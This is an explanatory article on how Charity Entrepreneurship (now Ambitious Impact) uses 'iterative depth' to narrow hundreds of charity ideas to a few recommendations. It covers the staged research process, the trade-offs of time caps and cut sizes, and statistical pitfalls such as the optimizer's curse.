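# Iterative depth: how Charity Entrepreneurship narrows hundreds of charity ideas to a few

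## What the method is and why Charity Entrepreneurship uses it

Iterative depth is a way of choosing among many options when research time is limited. Researchers look at every option briefly, set most aside, study the rest for longer, and repeat until only a few remain. The name comes from Charity Entrepreneurship (CE), a London organisation that uses the method to decide which new charities to help people start.

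Joey Savoie and Karolina Sarek co-founded Charity Entrepreneurship, which has run its incubation programme, a training course for founders, since 2018. In February 2024 the organisation took the trading name Ambitious Impact (AIM) and kept the old name for the programme (Charity Entrepreneurship, 2025, trustees' report). AIM starts with an intervention idea, meaning a specific thing a new charity could do, and then looks for founders, whereas most charities begin with a founder who already has a cause. The funder Coefficient Giving, in *How One Incubator Has Helped Launch 50 High-Impact Nonprofits* (2026), describes this as founding nonprofits "in reverse". Recent ideas include running mobile contraception clinics and campaigning for taxes on sugary drinks (AIM, *Introducing our newest recommended ideas*).

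Working in this order means that a poor choice of idea can waste years of founders' work as well as donors' seed grants, which have recently run from $150,000 to $190,000 per project (Charity Entrepreneurship, *Launch a charity that could transform animal welfare*). Samantha Kagel, Charity Entrepreneurship's chief executive since December 2025 (*About CE*), told Coefficient Giving that about a quarter of the charities close within two years. She thinks the share could be higher, and distinguishes failures of execution from failures of the idea. Her example of a failed idea is the Maternal Health Initiative. A large body of research on help for women after childbirth had tracked the wrong outcomes, and the charity discovered this only when it collected its own data.

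AIM makes these choices with few people. Charity Entrepreneurship reported that in the year to March 2025, research took about a fifth of staff time and the team shrank to three full-time employees.

AIM is changing part of the model for a round of animal charities that starts training in February 2027. It will mostly recommend "frontier problems", large problems without an obvious ready-made solution, and will pay founders for three months to work out what to do about them. The researchers still narrow more than 100 candidates to a shortlist, but most of the candidates are now problems rather than solutions.

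### What the term covers

Savoie and Agarwalla wrote in *Why EA meta, and the top 3 charity ideas in the space* that CE would research "EA meta" charities with the same techniques it used elsewhere: "broad research, iterative depth and systematic consideration". EA meta charities are one step removed from direct work, such as those that raise money for other charities or train their staff. The term comes from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find where money and time do the most good. Broad research means learning about a whole field before judging any idea in it. Systematic consideration, going by CE's other documents, means asking the same questions about every idea. Iterative depth determines how the team divides its research time. In the EA meta work, the team spoke to more than 40 experts, wrote short reports on about ten ideas, and wrote longer reports only on the ideas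 it would recommend.

Charity Entrepreneurship (CE) defines the method most plainly in its *Idea Sort Report*, written for the 2019/2020 research process, as going "deeper and deeper into fewer and fewer ideas". CE uses the same four research tools throughout, and all four appear at both the start and the end of the process described in its *Our Research Process 2019/2020*. Spending five minutes on a tool produces a rough score, while spending twenty hours produces a large part of a full report.

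### The four research tools

A cost-effectiveness analysis (CEA) estimates how much an intervention costs relative to the good it does, for example in dollars per life saved. Charity Entrepreneurship's final goal is to do the most good per dollar, and *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* ranks the tool's direct link to that goal as its greatest strength. The greatest weakness is the "optimizer's curse". Every estimate contains errors, so the top-ranked idea is more likely than the others to have had errors in its favour.

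A weighted factor model (WFM) is a table in which researchers score every idea on preset criteria, multiply each score by a preset weight and add up the results. Researchers ask the same questions about every idea, and no single number can dominate the total. But the method is rigid, and Charity Entrepreneurship also warned in *Weighted Factor Model* that it can make subjective judgements look like measurements.

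Expert view is Charity Entrepreneurship's name for evidence from people who know the field. These people range from a specialist in fish disease to a funder who can compare disease with transport as a problem for fish. Experts can quickly spot a flaw in a plan that would be hard to find by reading. But they can also be far harsher on an idea they dislike than on one they favour, and *Expert View* notes that it is hard to trace what an opinion is based on.

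In informed consideration, one researcher reads about an idea and judges it without a fixed list of questions. The researcher can therefore pursue a crucial consideration, a single question whose answer could reverse the verdict. For a therapy app, that might be whether therapy works online at all. The result depends heavily on the researcher, as Charity Entrepreneurship conceded in *Informed Consideration*, because a sceptic may spend the hours looking for flaws while an optimist would spend them on how to run the charity.

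CE uses all four tools because they go wrong in different ways. It cites a published estimate of deworming's cost-effectiveness that was about a hundred times too high, partly because of five errors found by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. CE argues that experts rarely change their view that much because of one startling number. For its final judgements in 2020, CE expected to give a quarter to a half of the weight to the WFM, roughly a fifth to a third each to CEAs and expert view, and a tenth to a fifth to informed consideration. These ranges were judgement calls. CE planned to check later which tools best predicted its recommendations, but this is a lenient test because the recommendations come from the same four tools.

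### The argument for narrowing in stages

CE's case starts from the claim that a few charities are far better than the rest. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Research* opens with this claim and offers no argument for it. AIM likewise takes it as known that impact is "power-lawed", meaning that a small share of projects produces most of the good. This matters because if most ideas on a long list were about equally good, it would be sensible to pick any sound one and spend the research budget on founding it.

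CE's own early estimates cannot fill the gap. In the 2020 sort, quick CEAs scored one idea at about 0.3 and another at 723 million, but CE attributed very high scores at this stage to error. The charities' record is more suggestive. The Lead Exposure Elimination Project, which came out of the programme, works with governments in over 40 countries, while a quarter of the portfolio closes within two years. However, some of that difference is due to the founders, and the figures do not separate their effect from that of the idea.

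There are too many ideas to study them all closely. In *Our Process for Narrowing Down Which Charity Ideas to Research* (2018), Charity Entrepreneurship (CE) put the number of possible ideas in animal advocacy alone in the thousands. In 2020 the team started with over 1,000 ideas across four cause areas, and a full report on one idea took eighty hours. Full reports on all of them would have taken 80,000 hours. CE counts 2,000 hours as 54 staff weeks, so that is more than forty years of work for one person, or about fourteen for a team of three.

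So most ideas will get little study or none, and the method works only if a brief look sorts them better than chance. In the *Idea Sort Report*, CE looked back over its earlier research and found that about half of its top charities came from ideas that had looked very strong within the first hour. The other half had surprised the team in one direction or the other. How strong this evidence is depends on what share of all ideas looked very strong after an hour, which CE does not give alongside it. If the share was one in ten, an idea in that group was nine times as likely to become a top charity as an idea outside it. If it was half, the first hour did not help predict which ideas would succeed. Early impressions also affected the outcome, since an idea that impressed nobody early on had less chance of getting the long study that might have made it a top charity. And this evidence concerns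 an hour of research, while each idea in 2020 got only twenty minutes.

CE's other, better defence of the quick cut is that every research team already drops ideas after very little thought whenever it chooses what to work on. A twenty-minute sort at least gives every idea on the list equal consideration and leaves a record of the scores.

CE does not found charities on the best quick scores alone because, as it said in 2018, shallow coverage would most likely leave out whether a new charity in the area would work, which a founder needs to know. It wanted final reports to include first-year plans and draft budgets, and to be specific enough that someone could start a charity from them with minimal further research. Savoie and Agarwalla kept their short reports private in case readers founded charities on exciting ideas that a closer look would have ruled out. The case of the Maternal Health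 Initiative suggests that even long study can miss a fatal problem when the published evidence is bad, so twenty minutes seems unlikely to be enough.

If all of this holds, CE should reserve its longer studies for ideas that survive the short ones. On its current research page, CE writes, "Ideas that we can't discredit move forward for further interrogation." Short studies might work because a single fatal flaw is enough to reject an idea and can be found in minutes, whereas a good case for the idea takes weeks to build. But the 2019/2020 documents describe a ranking, in which an idea can lose its place even if nobody has found anything wrong with it. In *Prioritizing Ideas*, Charity Entrepreneurship accordingly ruled no idea out completely, but expected to study only about the top third further in that round. Some ideas do come back. AIM considered low-risk loans for smallholder farmers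 in its 2024 round on income and growth but did not recommend them until the following year.

### Equal rigour

Staged study also addresses a general problem with comparisons that Sarek raised in *How to do research that matters*. The longer people study an idea, the more faults they find, so it tends to look worse than a rival nobody has examined. Sarek saw this in almost all of the charities that came through the programme. Founders were thrilled with an idea at first, lost confidence as they researched it, and regained confidence when they found even more faults in the alternatives. A founder who stops halfway through this process may switch to a worse idea because they haven't yet found its faults.

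Sarek's remedy is to fix the questions and the hours for each in advance, then apply both equally to every option. Iterative depth does this within a stage, where every idea gets the same few minutes or hours, but it can't do so between stages. After eighty hours, a surviving idea may well look worse than a discarded one did after twenty minutes, but by Sarek's reasoning this is no reason to regret the choice. CE had the same difficulty with ideas added late to its list. It expected them to look worse simply because better estimates would be available for them, but included them anyway. The evidence for this pattern is Sarek's observation of founders, without counts, though the optimizer's curse gives an independent reason to expect it, because the highest early scores are the most likely to fall.

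### Time caps

Allotting equal hours means deciding how many, and research has no natural stopping point. In a post on what he called time capping, Joey Savoie pointed out that the same topic can fill an hour or an entire PhD. Without a limit, people drift towards whatever absorbs them. CE therefore sets a time cap, a limit on hours, before starting each piece of research.

In the post's example, CE had published one-page reports on 15 kinds of animal, spending one to five hours on each, to get a rough sense of which to prioritise. In the same time, it could have written seven reports at double the depth or thirty at half. Savoie objected that critics always ask for more work on the report in front of them but seldom say which other reports they would give up for it. He applied the same reasoning to years of research. Five years of research on animals would almost certainly produce better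 recommendations than one, but the four extra years could have gone to four other fields. If each of those fields led to two new charities, the extra research on animals would mean eight fewer charities started.

The arithmetic assumes that those eight would have been worth starting. Savoie also asserted, without data, that the first 10% of effort often captures 90% of a task's value. The case for very short caps depends on something like that being true, but any team with a fixed budget needs some cap either way.

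One commenter on the post described a case where a time cap would have done harm. After a couple of days' research, the commenter had concluded that the percentage of vegetarians and vegans in the United States was rising and planned to publish within the week. Conflicting evidence then turned up, the research took months, and the answer changed. The commenter's rule of thumb was to keep going as long as new evidence keeps changing your mind. That suits a question whose answer is the finished product. In a staged process, an early answer mostly determines which ideas get more research time. An idea that looks too good after twenty minutes will be examined for longer later, but one that looks too bad won't be, unless someone brings it back in another year.

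## How a research round runs, from the idea list to the final reports

A research round narrows a long list of ideas in one cause area to a few recommendations. Charity Entrepreneurship (CE) has revised the steps repeatedly. The version in its *Our Research Process 2023-2024* has seven stages, each with a time cap, and CE varies the process by cause area.

The team first spends about 30 hours designing the round. It picks the measures it will use, writes templates and chooses a benchmark idea to compare the others with. Each researcher also spends about 30 hours reading about the field.

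For its final choice of global health policy ideas, CE wanted ones five times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities, including the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets. It then looked, in order, for good evidence, few ways for a new charity to fail, variety among the recommendations and the highest expected value. If CE keeps to this order, a well-evidenced idea that meets the cost-effectiveness standard can be chosen over one with weaker evidence but a higher estimate.

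Charity Entrepreneurship (CE) changes its criteria between rounds, so an idea that passed in one round could fail in the next. In 2020 and 2021, CE favoured policy charities, which can usually absorb only limited sums. In its global health round of late 2022 and early 2023, it looked for charities that could absorb $5 million or more within five years and needed only to match GiveWell's top charities on cost-effectiveness, because GiveWell and similar funders seemed to have plenty of money to give.

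### From the long list to the deep dives

Listing 150 to 400 ideas takes about 50 hours. The ideas come from experts, other organisations, reading and CE's own staff. The team groups them into categories and removes any that are obviously poor.

The first big cut takes about 120 hours. Researchers look for considerations that would rule out whole groups of ideas, and merge ideas that are nearly the same. Two researchers then rate each idea independently, each spending 2 to 12 minutes on it. After some further research, the team meets and keeps about 50 ideas. Charity Entrepreneurship describes this as keeping a quarter, which is right for a list of 200 ideas, but 50 out of 400 is one in eight. In a round on health security, which covers pandemics and other sudden threats to public health, it described the ratings as intuitive assessments. Staff judged each idea by how many lives they expected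 it to save over the next 50 years, and took 41 of 150 ideas forward.

The next stage takes about 130 hours and has three tests. Researchers first spend 40 minutes per idea on the evidence, looking for randomised trials, national data, agreement among experts and cases where the idea has already worked. They then drop the weakest fifth, so they have about ten fewer ideas to model. Next, each team member spends 15 minutes per idea scoring the rest on a "paths to failure" WFM, which covers the reasons an idea might not become a successful charity, such as being hard to run. Finally, researchers spend half an hour per idea on a rough CEA and compare the result with the benchmark. About 15 ideas remain.

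The team then spends about 150 hours on the 15 remaining ideas, or ten hours each. For every idea, it interviews at least one expert and writes down between one and six crucial considerations or arguments against the idea, then spends an hour and a half on each. The researchers therefore start actively looking for reasons to reject an idea only after it has survived two cuts. They finish with a ranked list of about ten ideas.

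Deep dives on the top five to ten ideas take 700 to 900 hours in total, or 70 to 180 hours per idea, depending on how many there are. Researchers map the causal chain from what the charity would do to the people or animals it would help, and assess the evidence for each link. They compare countries with a weighted factor model, interview more experts, build a full cost-effectiveness analysis and ask outside experts to review the work. The team selects two to four ideas at a final meeting, then spends another 5 to 30 hours polishing the reports and collecting contacts and reading lists for the founders.

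In the 2022–2023 global health round, four staff and several research fellows narrowed over 300 ideas to four recommendations in six months. Smaller projects on family planning and education added two more finalists that did not come from the long list.

### Earlier versions

The table compares this process with three earlier ones. The total hours are sums of CE's figures for each stage, except for 2018–2019, for which CE gave an overall estimate.

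| Version | Starting list | Narrowing | Final reports | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019, animals only | Several hundred ideas, split into about 52 animals, countries, asks and approaches | Rank each kind separately, then combine the best into about 50 ideas | About 8, at 50 hours each | About 2,000 |
| 2019–2020, per cause area | About 300 ideas | 20 minutes each, then 2 hours each on about 30 | About 10, at 80 hours each | About 985 |
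| 2021–2022 | 200–350 ideas | Two quick ratings (keep 60), three half-hour checks (keep 15), then 5–10 hours each | 5–10, at 700–900 hours in all | About 1,475–1,700 |
| 2023–2024 | 150–400 ideas | Two quick ratings (keep 50), 85 minutes of checks (keep 15), then interviews and crucial considerations | 5–10, at 700–900 hours in all | About 1,185–1,410, plus 30 per researcher |

Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Research Process 2021-2022* describes seven stages after an initial design stage, and the process is close to the later one. In 2023–2024, CE kept the hours for deep dives unchanged and saved time earlier in the process. It cut the first prioritisation from 190 hours to 120 and reduced the 250 hours it had allowed for design and background reading.

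Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Research Process 2018/2019* describes the oldest version of the process, which differs from the later ones. The team had several hundred possible ideas, too many to study closely, so it ranked their parts instead. It planned about 15 reports on animals, 12 on countries, 12 on asks (the improvement a charity would request, such as cage-free housing) and 13 on approaches (the way of getting it, such as lobbying a government). It would then combine the best of each. Its example of a combined idea was lobbying the Thai government for better aeration of the water in catfish farms.

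This saves a lot of work. The 52 parts can form over 28,000 combinations, and if CE kept the top three of each kind, it would look at only 81 of them, less than 0.3%. But a part's score is roughly an average over all the combinations it could belong to, and a part can be much better in one combination than in the rest. Suppose a country ranks in the middle because its government rarely acts on animal welfare, and aeration ranks in the middle because most farmers have little reason to pay for it. If farmers in that country keep losing fish to low oxygen, they might adopt aeration readily. The combination could be better than any made from top-ranked parts, but the team would drop it along with its parts.

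CE saw the opposite problem, that the top-ranked parts of an idea might not fit together. For example, lobbying the Chinese government might be a poor idea even if China was a top country and government lobbying a top approach. CE planned to discard such combinations and ask experts about the rest. It also took a country's priority animals into account when ranking countries, which would catch some good matches. From 2019–2020 it ranked whole ideas instead. Charity Entrepreneurship (2020) recommended work on shrimp welfare and chose Vietnam for that idea because experts thought aeration was especially needed there.

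### Twenty minutes per idea

In the 2019–2020 sort, researchers allotted five minutes per idea to each of the four research tools. They did a separate cost-effectiveness analysis and weighted factor model for every idea. Five minutes is too short to find and interview a specialist, so they asked experts on the cause area about several ideas at once. They also spent most of the time for informed consideration reading about the whole cause area.

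Charity Entrepreneurship then had to combine the four scores into one. WFM scores ran from 4 to 40 and informed consideration scores from 1 to 10, so adding them would have given the WFM about four times the weight. Charity Entrepreneurship considered using Z-scores, a standard way of making scores on different scales comparable. A Z-score is the score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread.

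The CEA results made Z-scores useless. One idea scored 0.3, another about 125,000 and another 723 million. Judging by the Z-scores CE reported, the highest results pulled the average up to roughly 11 million and the standard deviation to roughly 300 million. As a result, the Z-scores for the ideas at 0.3 and 125,000 differed by only 0.0004, although one estimate was over 400,000 times the other. The idea at 723 million had a Z-score of 2.35.

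CE used percentiles instead, which depend only on an idea's rank within its cause area. The three ideas were at the 16th, 95th and 99th percentiles. The gap between the lower two grew from almost nothing to 79 points, while the gap between the upper two, at 125,000 and 723 million, shrank to four. CE wanted both effects, because a five-minute CEA could easily be wrong by several orders of magnitude, and an error of that size near the top of the list would now hardly change an idea's score.

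The final score was the average of the four percentiles. An idea at the 99th percentile on its CEA and the 50th on everything else would average 62, and would rank below one at the 75th percentile on all four. The method therefore favours ideas that do fairly well on everything over ideas with one extraordinary result. If the estimate of 723 million had been roughly right, the idea's score would have reflected very little of it. Taking logarithms of the CEA results before calculating Z-scores would have been a compromise, turning the three results into about –0.5, 5.1 and 8.9. This would have kept more of the gap at the top, but also more of the error.

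CE used the tools in a different order in each cause area to find out which order worked best:

| Cause area | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | WFM | CEA | Expert view | Informed consideration |
| Mental health | CEA | WFM | Informed consideration | Expert view |
| Health policy | Expert view | Informed consideration | WFM | CEA |
| Family planning | Informed consideration | Expert view | CEA | WFM |

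Each tool appears once in every position, which is a sensible experimental design. But CE tried each order in only one cause area, so it could not tell whether a good result came from the order or the subject. CE also applied all four tools to every idea, so the order could matter only if what a researcher learned with one tool affected the scores on the next.

In the two-hour stage, Charity Entrepreneurship (CE) spent all the time on one tool, because it thought that half an hour on each of the four would add little to the first sort. It chose the tool to suit the field. In family planning, CE consulted experts because they mostly agreed with each other. In mental health, it built cost-effectiveness analyses because it expected large differences in cost-effectiveness and knew of few models that compared interventions. Animal advocacy had little hard data and its experts were divided, so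 CE used a weighted factor model, which could draw on several kinds of information. Health policy ideas varied so much that CE chose informed consideration for its flexibility.

### The health policy round of 2020

The list in Charity Entrepreneurship's *Health and Development Policy* (2020) had 256 ideas. Many came from GiveWell, the World Health Organization and the Copenhagen Consensus Center, a think tank that compares policies by their costs and benefits. The team had meant to test an order that put expert view first, but expert view took the longest and finished last. The sort left 31 ideas, or 12%. In the mental health round, Charity Entrepreneurship narrowed 299 ideas to 33, or 11%.

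Researchers then spent two hours on each of the 31 ideas. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Top Health and Development Policy Charity Ideas We're Researching in 2020* (2020) ranks the ideas and gives a short explanation for each. Of the 22 ideas that dropped out, CE noted for eight that others were already doing the work or that the field was crowded. Adding iodine to salt, for example, looked cheap and lasting, but a new charity would have had trouble making a difference. These judgements are about whether to found a charity, so a rejected intervention may still be excellent.

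Other ideas fell because the evidence looked weaker on closer inspection. Campaigns to inform voters about candidates looked encouraging at first, but the researcher then found an analysis of seven randomised trials that showed no effect on how people voted, and the idea finished last. Gender quotas in politics came second to last, partly because the evidence was more mixed than CE had thought.

For its top-ranked ideas, CE relied heavily on research by others. It cited GiveWell in favour of both lead paint regulation and alcohol control, the World Bank on new antimicrobial drugs, and the Copenhagen Consensus Center on crops bred to contain more nutrients. Relying on existing research is an efficient use of two hours, but it favours ideas that somebody has already studied. One exception, ranked fourth, was a proposal from a recent forum post for an organisation that would research economic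 growth.

CE merged two of the top nine ideas, research on antimicrobials and on cluster headaches, into a broader proposal to influence government research spending. That left seven for 80-hour reports. At the planned rates, the first sort would have taken about 85 hours, the two-hour stage 62 and the seven reports 560. CE recommended only lead paint regulation and alcohol regulation. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Global Health and Development Reports* lists research spending, growth policy and aid quality among the ideas CE considered in 2020 but did not recommend.

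Lead paint regulation had ranked first after two hours of research. Lead badly damages health and incomes, only 36% of countries regulated it in paint, and hardly anyone seemed to oppose regulation. For the longer report, the researchers identified crucial considerations, consulted experts, and then built a weighted factor model and a cost-effectiveness analysis. The analysis modelled a new regulation in an average sub-Saharan African country that had none. Charity Entrepreneurship ran simulations to see how uncertain inputs affected the result, and made a separate estimate that allowed for what the founders and donors would otherwise have done.

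The main estimate was $156 per disability-adjusted life year (DALY) averted, with economic gains converted into the same unit. A DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. By the same estimate, each dollar would return $74. Both figures are uncertain. CE assumed that paint caused a quarter of all lead exposure, which it considered cautious, and it had doubts about the evidence linking lead exposure to lower earnings.

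During the longer study, CE also heard a serious objection from the International Pollutants Elimination Network (IPEN), which had already helped pass lead paint rules in more than 20 countries. IPEN said the main shortage was money and suggested that supporting existing groups might do more good than founding another. CE had marked down several ideas at the two-hour stage for much the same reason. This time it could look further, and it found promising countries in sub-Saharan Africa where IPEN had no partner. Even at the two-hour stage, CE didn't always reject an idea on these grounds. It kept the nutrient-rich crops although the charity HarvestPlus was already working on them.

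Alcohol regulation had the better cost-effectiveness estimates, at $96 per DALY and a return of $115 per dollar. But CE was more cautious about it because a charity would face a powerful industry and might struggle to raise money. Lucia Coulter and Jack Rafferty founded the Lead Exposure Elimination Project later in 2020 with a $60,000 grant from Charity Entrepreneurship (2020). Their first project was in Malawi, where lead paint's share of the market fell by more than half in two years, according to Coefficient Giving.

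### How ideas reach AIM now

Research rounds are now one of three ways for an idea to get a recommendation. Ambitious Impact (AIM) also accepts ideas from collaborators it trusts and from applicants to the programme who bring their own. It aims to judge all ideas by the same criteria, but those from outside a round have not been sorted against hundreds of others. How they compare therefore depends on how well AIM has set its standard for a recommendation.

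Applicants can't always bring their own ideas. For the September 2026 cohort, Ambitious Impact turned away people who already had an idea for a global health and development charity. But in a special round on making philanthropy more effective, Charity Entrepreneurship invited experienced people to bring ideas because the area was less explored.

AIM has also changed its view of what to ask about an idea. In a 2026 taxonomy of charities, it admitted that it had made poor decisions by applying the same research template to everything. It now classifies an idea first by the outcome it aims for, such as physical health or farmed animal welfare, and by its mechanism, such as delivering a service or changing a policy.

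The next question is who has to act for the idea to succeed. If the charity does most of the work itself, researchers should concentrate on how much each person benefits and how cheaply the charity can reach them. If success depends on persuading others, they should study who makes the decision and what those people want. Lead paint and tobacco taxes are both health policy, but paint regulators mostly need technical help, while a tobacco tax campaign has to overcome an organised industry. CE had found the same difference between lead and alcohol in 2020.

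For ideas that depend on persuasion, AIM suggests choosing a promising jurisdiction before choosing a policy, because contacts take years to build and opportunities are hard to predict. This is partly a return to the 2018–2019 method, in which CE ranked countries separately. But AIM now looks for places where several good policies are realistic, so a country's score depends on what a charity could do there.

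Finally, AIM considers how much of the charity's model others have already proved. Notify Health is copying another charity, Suvita, in Nigeria, so the main question is whether Nigeria is similar enough to the places where Suvita works. Fish Welfare Initiative had to work out what to do as it went along. For an idea like that, desk research reaches its limit sooner, and researchers should identify the assumptions that founders need to test early. AIM also thinks it has spent too much effort on CEAs for speculative ideas compared with copies of proven ones.

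Asking different questions about different ideas should make the deep dives more useful. But it makes the early stages harder, because CE compares ideas in its quick sorts by asking the same questions about all of them. AIM warns that its categories overlap and are only a rough guide.

In its June 2026 update, *Growth Research, a Methods Site, and SADs 2.0 (AIM Research Update)*, Ambitious Impact (AIM) announced a public site for its research guidance. The site includes notes on prioritisation and cost-effectiveness, AIM's current views on particular topics, and the material from a research training course it has since closed. AIM also began a new search for ideas on livelihoods and economic growth, and anyone can add to the initial list through an online form.

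## How many ideas to keep, how long to spend, and what can go wrong

In its plan for 2019–2020, Charity Entrepreneurship (CE) set aside 100 hours to list 1,200 ideas across four cause areas, 400 for the twenty-minute sort, 240 for the two-hour stage and 3,200 for eighty-hour reports on the last 40 ideas. The reports made up 81% of the 3,940 planned hours.

In the first and largest cut, researchers would drop about 1,080 of the 1,200 ideas using a tenth of the total hours. Whether that is enough time depends on how often a twenty-minute look misses an excellent idea, and on how much longer it would take to miss fewer.

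### The chance of losing the best idea

CE has not published a measure of how accurate its quick scores are. The example below uses hypothetical figures to show how much accuracy matters.

Suppose the true values of 300 ideas follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), as do their first scores, and the correlation between the two is r. At r = 0 the scores are pure noise, and at r = 1 they rank the ideas perfectly. The best idea's true value is, on average, about 2.88 standard deviations above the mean. If r = 0.5, its score will average half of that, 1.44, with a standard deviation of 0.87. An idea needs a score of about 1.28 to reach the top 10%, so the best idea survives about 57% of the time.

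| Correlation of first score with true value | Best idea survives a cut to the top 10% (30 ideas) | Best idea survives a cut to the top 25% (75 ideas) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 33% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 81% |
| 0.7 | 85% | 97% |

CE believes that a few ideas are far better than the rest. The same percentages apply in that case if the logarithm of value follows a bell curve and r is the correlation with that logarithm, but losing the best idea then means losing more value. If one standard deviation meant a tenfold difference in value, the best idea would typically do about twice as much good as the second best.

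At r = 0.5, keeping 75 ideas instead of 30 raises the best idea's chance of surviving the cut from 57% to 81%. The 45 extra ideas add 90 hours of work if the next stage takes two hours per idea, but 3,600 hours if it takes eighty. So it makes sense to keep more ideas when the next stage is short and fewer when it is long. Charity Entrepreneurship has moved in this direction. In its 2023–2024 process, it aimed to keep about a quarter of the ideas after the first ratings, compared with a tenth in the earlier plan, and deep dives took about 60% of the hours.

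Part of the gain from keeping 75 ideas disappears at the next cut, because they compete for the same ten deep reports. If the two-hour scores correlate at 0.7 with true value and their errors are unrelated to the errors in the first scores, keeping 75 ideas raises the best idea's chance of getting a deep report from a little over 50% to about 60%.

The team could instead spend forty minutes on each idea in the first look, which would take an extra 100 hours per cause area. If the second twenty minutes were as informative as the first and their errors were unrelated, r would rise from 0.5 to 0.63, and the best idea would be among the 30 kept about 76% of the time. That is slightly less than the 81% from keeping 75 ideas, but the next cut would be no harsher than before.

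### Errors that more rounds leave in place

Those gains depend on the errors in each new look being independent of earlier ones. If half the error variance instead comes from a constant source, such as a researcher's distrust of policy work, doubling the time raises the best idea's chance only to about 65%. Further study of the same kind could not raise it above 76%.

Several features of CE's 2020 process could have carried the same error from one stage to the next. The main researcher in each cause area came up with the ideas, which CE said was partly to build up knowledge for later reports. In health policy, the team used informed consideration at all three stages, and CE assigned that tool to the lead researcher on each report. A researcher who undervalued an idea in the first sort might well have done so again after spending two hours on it. In the later process, two people rate each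 idea independently, which reduces the effect of one person's views but not of opinions the whole team holds.

Published research can mislead researchers at every stage of the selection process, as the Maternal Health Initiative found. The charity worked on family planning guidance for women who had recently given birth, one of the eight recommendations in Charity Entrepreneurship's *2020 Top Charity Ideas* (2020).

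More rounds also cannot recover ideas that never made the list. In the example, doubling the list from 300 to 600 ideas makes the best one only about 0.2 standard deviations better, if the new ideas are as good on average as the old ones. At CE's 2020 rates, listing and sorting the extra 300 would take 125 hours. Leaving out a whole type of idea is a more serious problem, because that type might be better on average than anything the team considered.

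Outsiders can help AIM find some of the ideas it missed and reconsider some it wrongly dropped. Kagel told Coefficient Giving that existing charities suggest problems they have noticed but can't take on, and that research partners send new evidence on ideas that previously fell short. This works best for ideas that somebody outside AIM already cares about.

Late additions look worse than older ideas for much the same reason that the leaders at any stage look too good.

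### Why the leaders look too good

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people should expect the option with the highest estimate to fall short of that estimate, even if the estimates are neither too high nor too low on average.

If three options are all worth exactly zero and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate will average 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. Real differences between the options reduce this disappointment. If the true values are one unit apart, the best option gets the highest estimate 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54. A correction by Smith and Winkler (2007) attributed the paper's original figure of 0.22 to a mistake in their simulation.

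The effect grows with the number of options and the size of the errors, and both are large in a quick sort of hundreds of ideas. In the 300-idea example with r = 0.5, suppose each score is an unbiased estimate of an idea's value. The idea with the highest score will look about 5.8 standard deviations of true value better than average, but will really be about 1.4 better. It is still worth studying, though three quarters of its apparent lead is error.

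A deeper stage partly corrects this. The team chose the survivors before making the new estimates, so if the new errors are unrelated to the old ones, inflated scores will tend to fall. But the team then picks the highest of the new estimates, which brings back a smaller version of the curse. Among ten finalists of equal value, the highest estimate would be too high by about 1.5 times the standard deviation of the errors in a deep report.

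Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian adjustment, which pulls each estimate towards what one would have expected before doing the analysis. In the simplest case:

adjusted value = w × estimate + (1 − w) × average value of such ideas

The weight w is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. In the example, w equals r squared, so it is 0.25 for a score with r = 0.5 and 0.49 for one with r = 0.7.

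The same adjustment makes late additions comparable with older ideas. Suppose an idea from the first sort has an estimate 4 units above average, with r = 0.5, and a better-studied late addition has an estimate 2.5 units above average, with r = 0.7. After adjustment, the first is worth 1 unit above average and the second about 1.2, so the late addition is the better bet despite its lower original estimate.

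The weights are hard to choose because nobody observes the true values. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) responded to a critic, Noah Haber, who had proposed ranking programmes by a cautious estimate, such as the 20th percentile of the plausible range. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, preferred to adjust individual inputs. For example, it counts only 13% of the income gain found in the main trial of childhood deworming, because no other study has replicated the result and the gain seems implausibly large. For vitamin A supplements, it counts 74% of the measured effect. GiveWell thinks these discounts mostly deal with the curse, but it acknowledged that it cannot check most of them and had sometimes trusted noisy data too much.

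### What CE's results can show about its early cuts

CE's finding about the first hour of research covers only ideas that got further study, so it can't show how many good ideas CE dropped. The finding would have been the same even if fifty rejected ideas had been as good as the top charities.

To find out, CE would have to study some of its rejects. A full test, with eighty-hour reports on ten rejects chosen at random, would take 800 hours, a fifth of the 2019–2020 plan. Even if none of the ten earned a recommendation, CE could not rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, that about a quarter of all rejects deserved one. A shorter test would be to mix 30 random rejects into the two-hour stage, without telling the researchers which they were, and count how many reached the top ten. This would take 60 hours and catch only the mistakes that two hours of research can reveal, but CE could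 avoid those mistakes most easily.

Outsiders can't easily run such a test from the published scores. In its notes on the health security round, Charity Entrepreneurship warned that a good idea might score low just because someone capable was already working on it. It also asked readers not to assume that an idea was bad because it had been dropped.

CE appears not to have published the correlations it planned between its five-minute scores and its eventual recommendations. Even a perfect correlation would not show that the charities do any good, and any correlation would be hard to interpret. If CE included the whole list, every idea with a low first score would count as not recommended, largely because that score had already removed it. If CE included only the ideas that passed the first round, their scores would all be high, leaving little variation to compare with the recommendations.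 In the example, a correlation of 0.5 across all 300 ideas falls to about 0.23 among the top 30.

The published lists allow a rough check on the later stages. *Charity Entrepreneurship's 2020 Research Plans* (Sarek, 2020) lists 31 ideas the team chose for in-depth research across the four areas. CE recommended seven of them and carried over an eighth recommendation from the previous year. So about three quarters of the ideas that looked best after the two-hour stage were not recommended. Longer study did not necessarily show that these ideas were weak, since CE wanted only one to four charities per area.

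In health policy, the two-hour ranking agreed well with the final recommendations. Charity Entrepreneurship had ranked lead paint regulation first and alcohol control third, and it later recommended these two from seven finalists. If it had chosen two finalists at random, both would have come from the top three about one time in seven. But the deep reports were not an independent test of the ranking, because Charity Entrepreneurship planned to start each one by stating its prior view and to work through the ideas from most to least promising.

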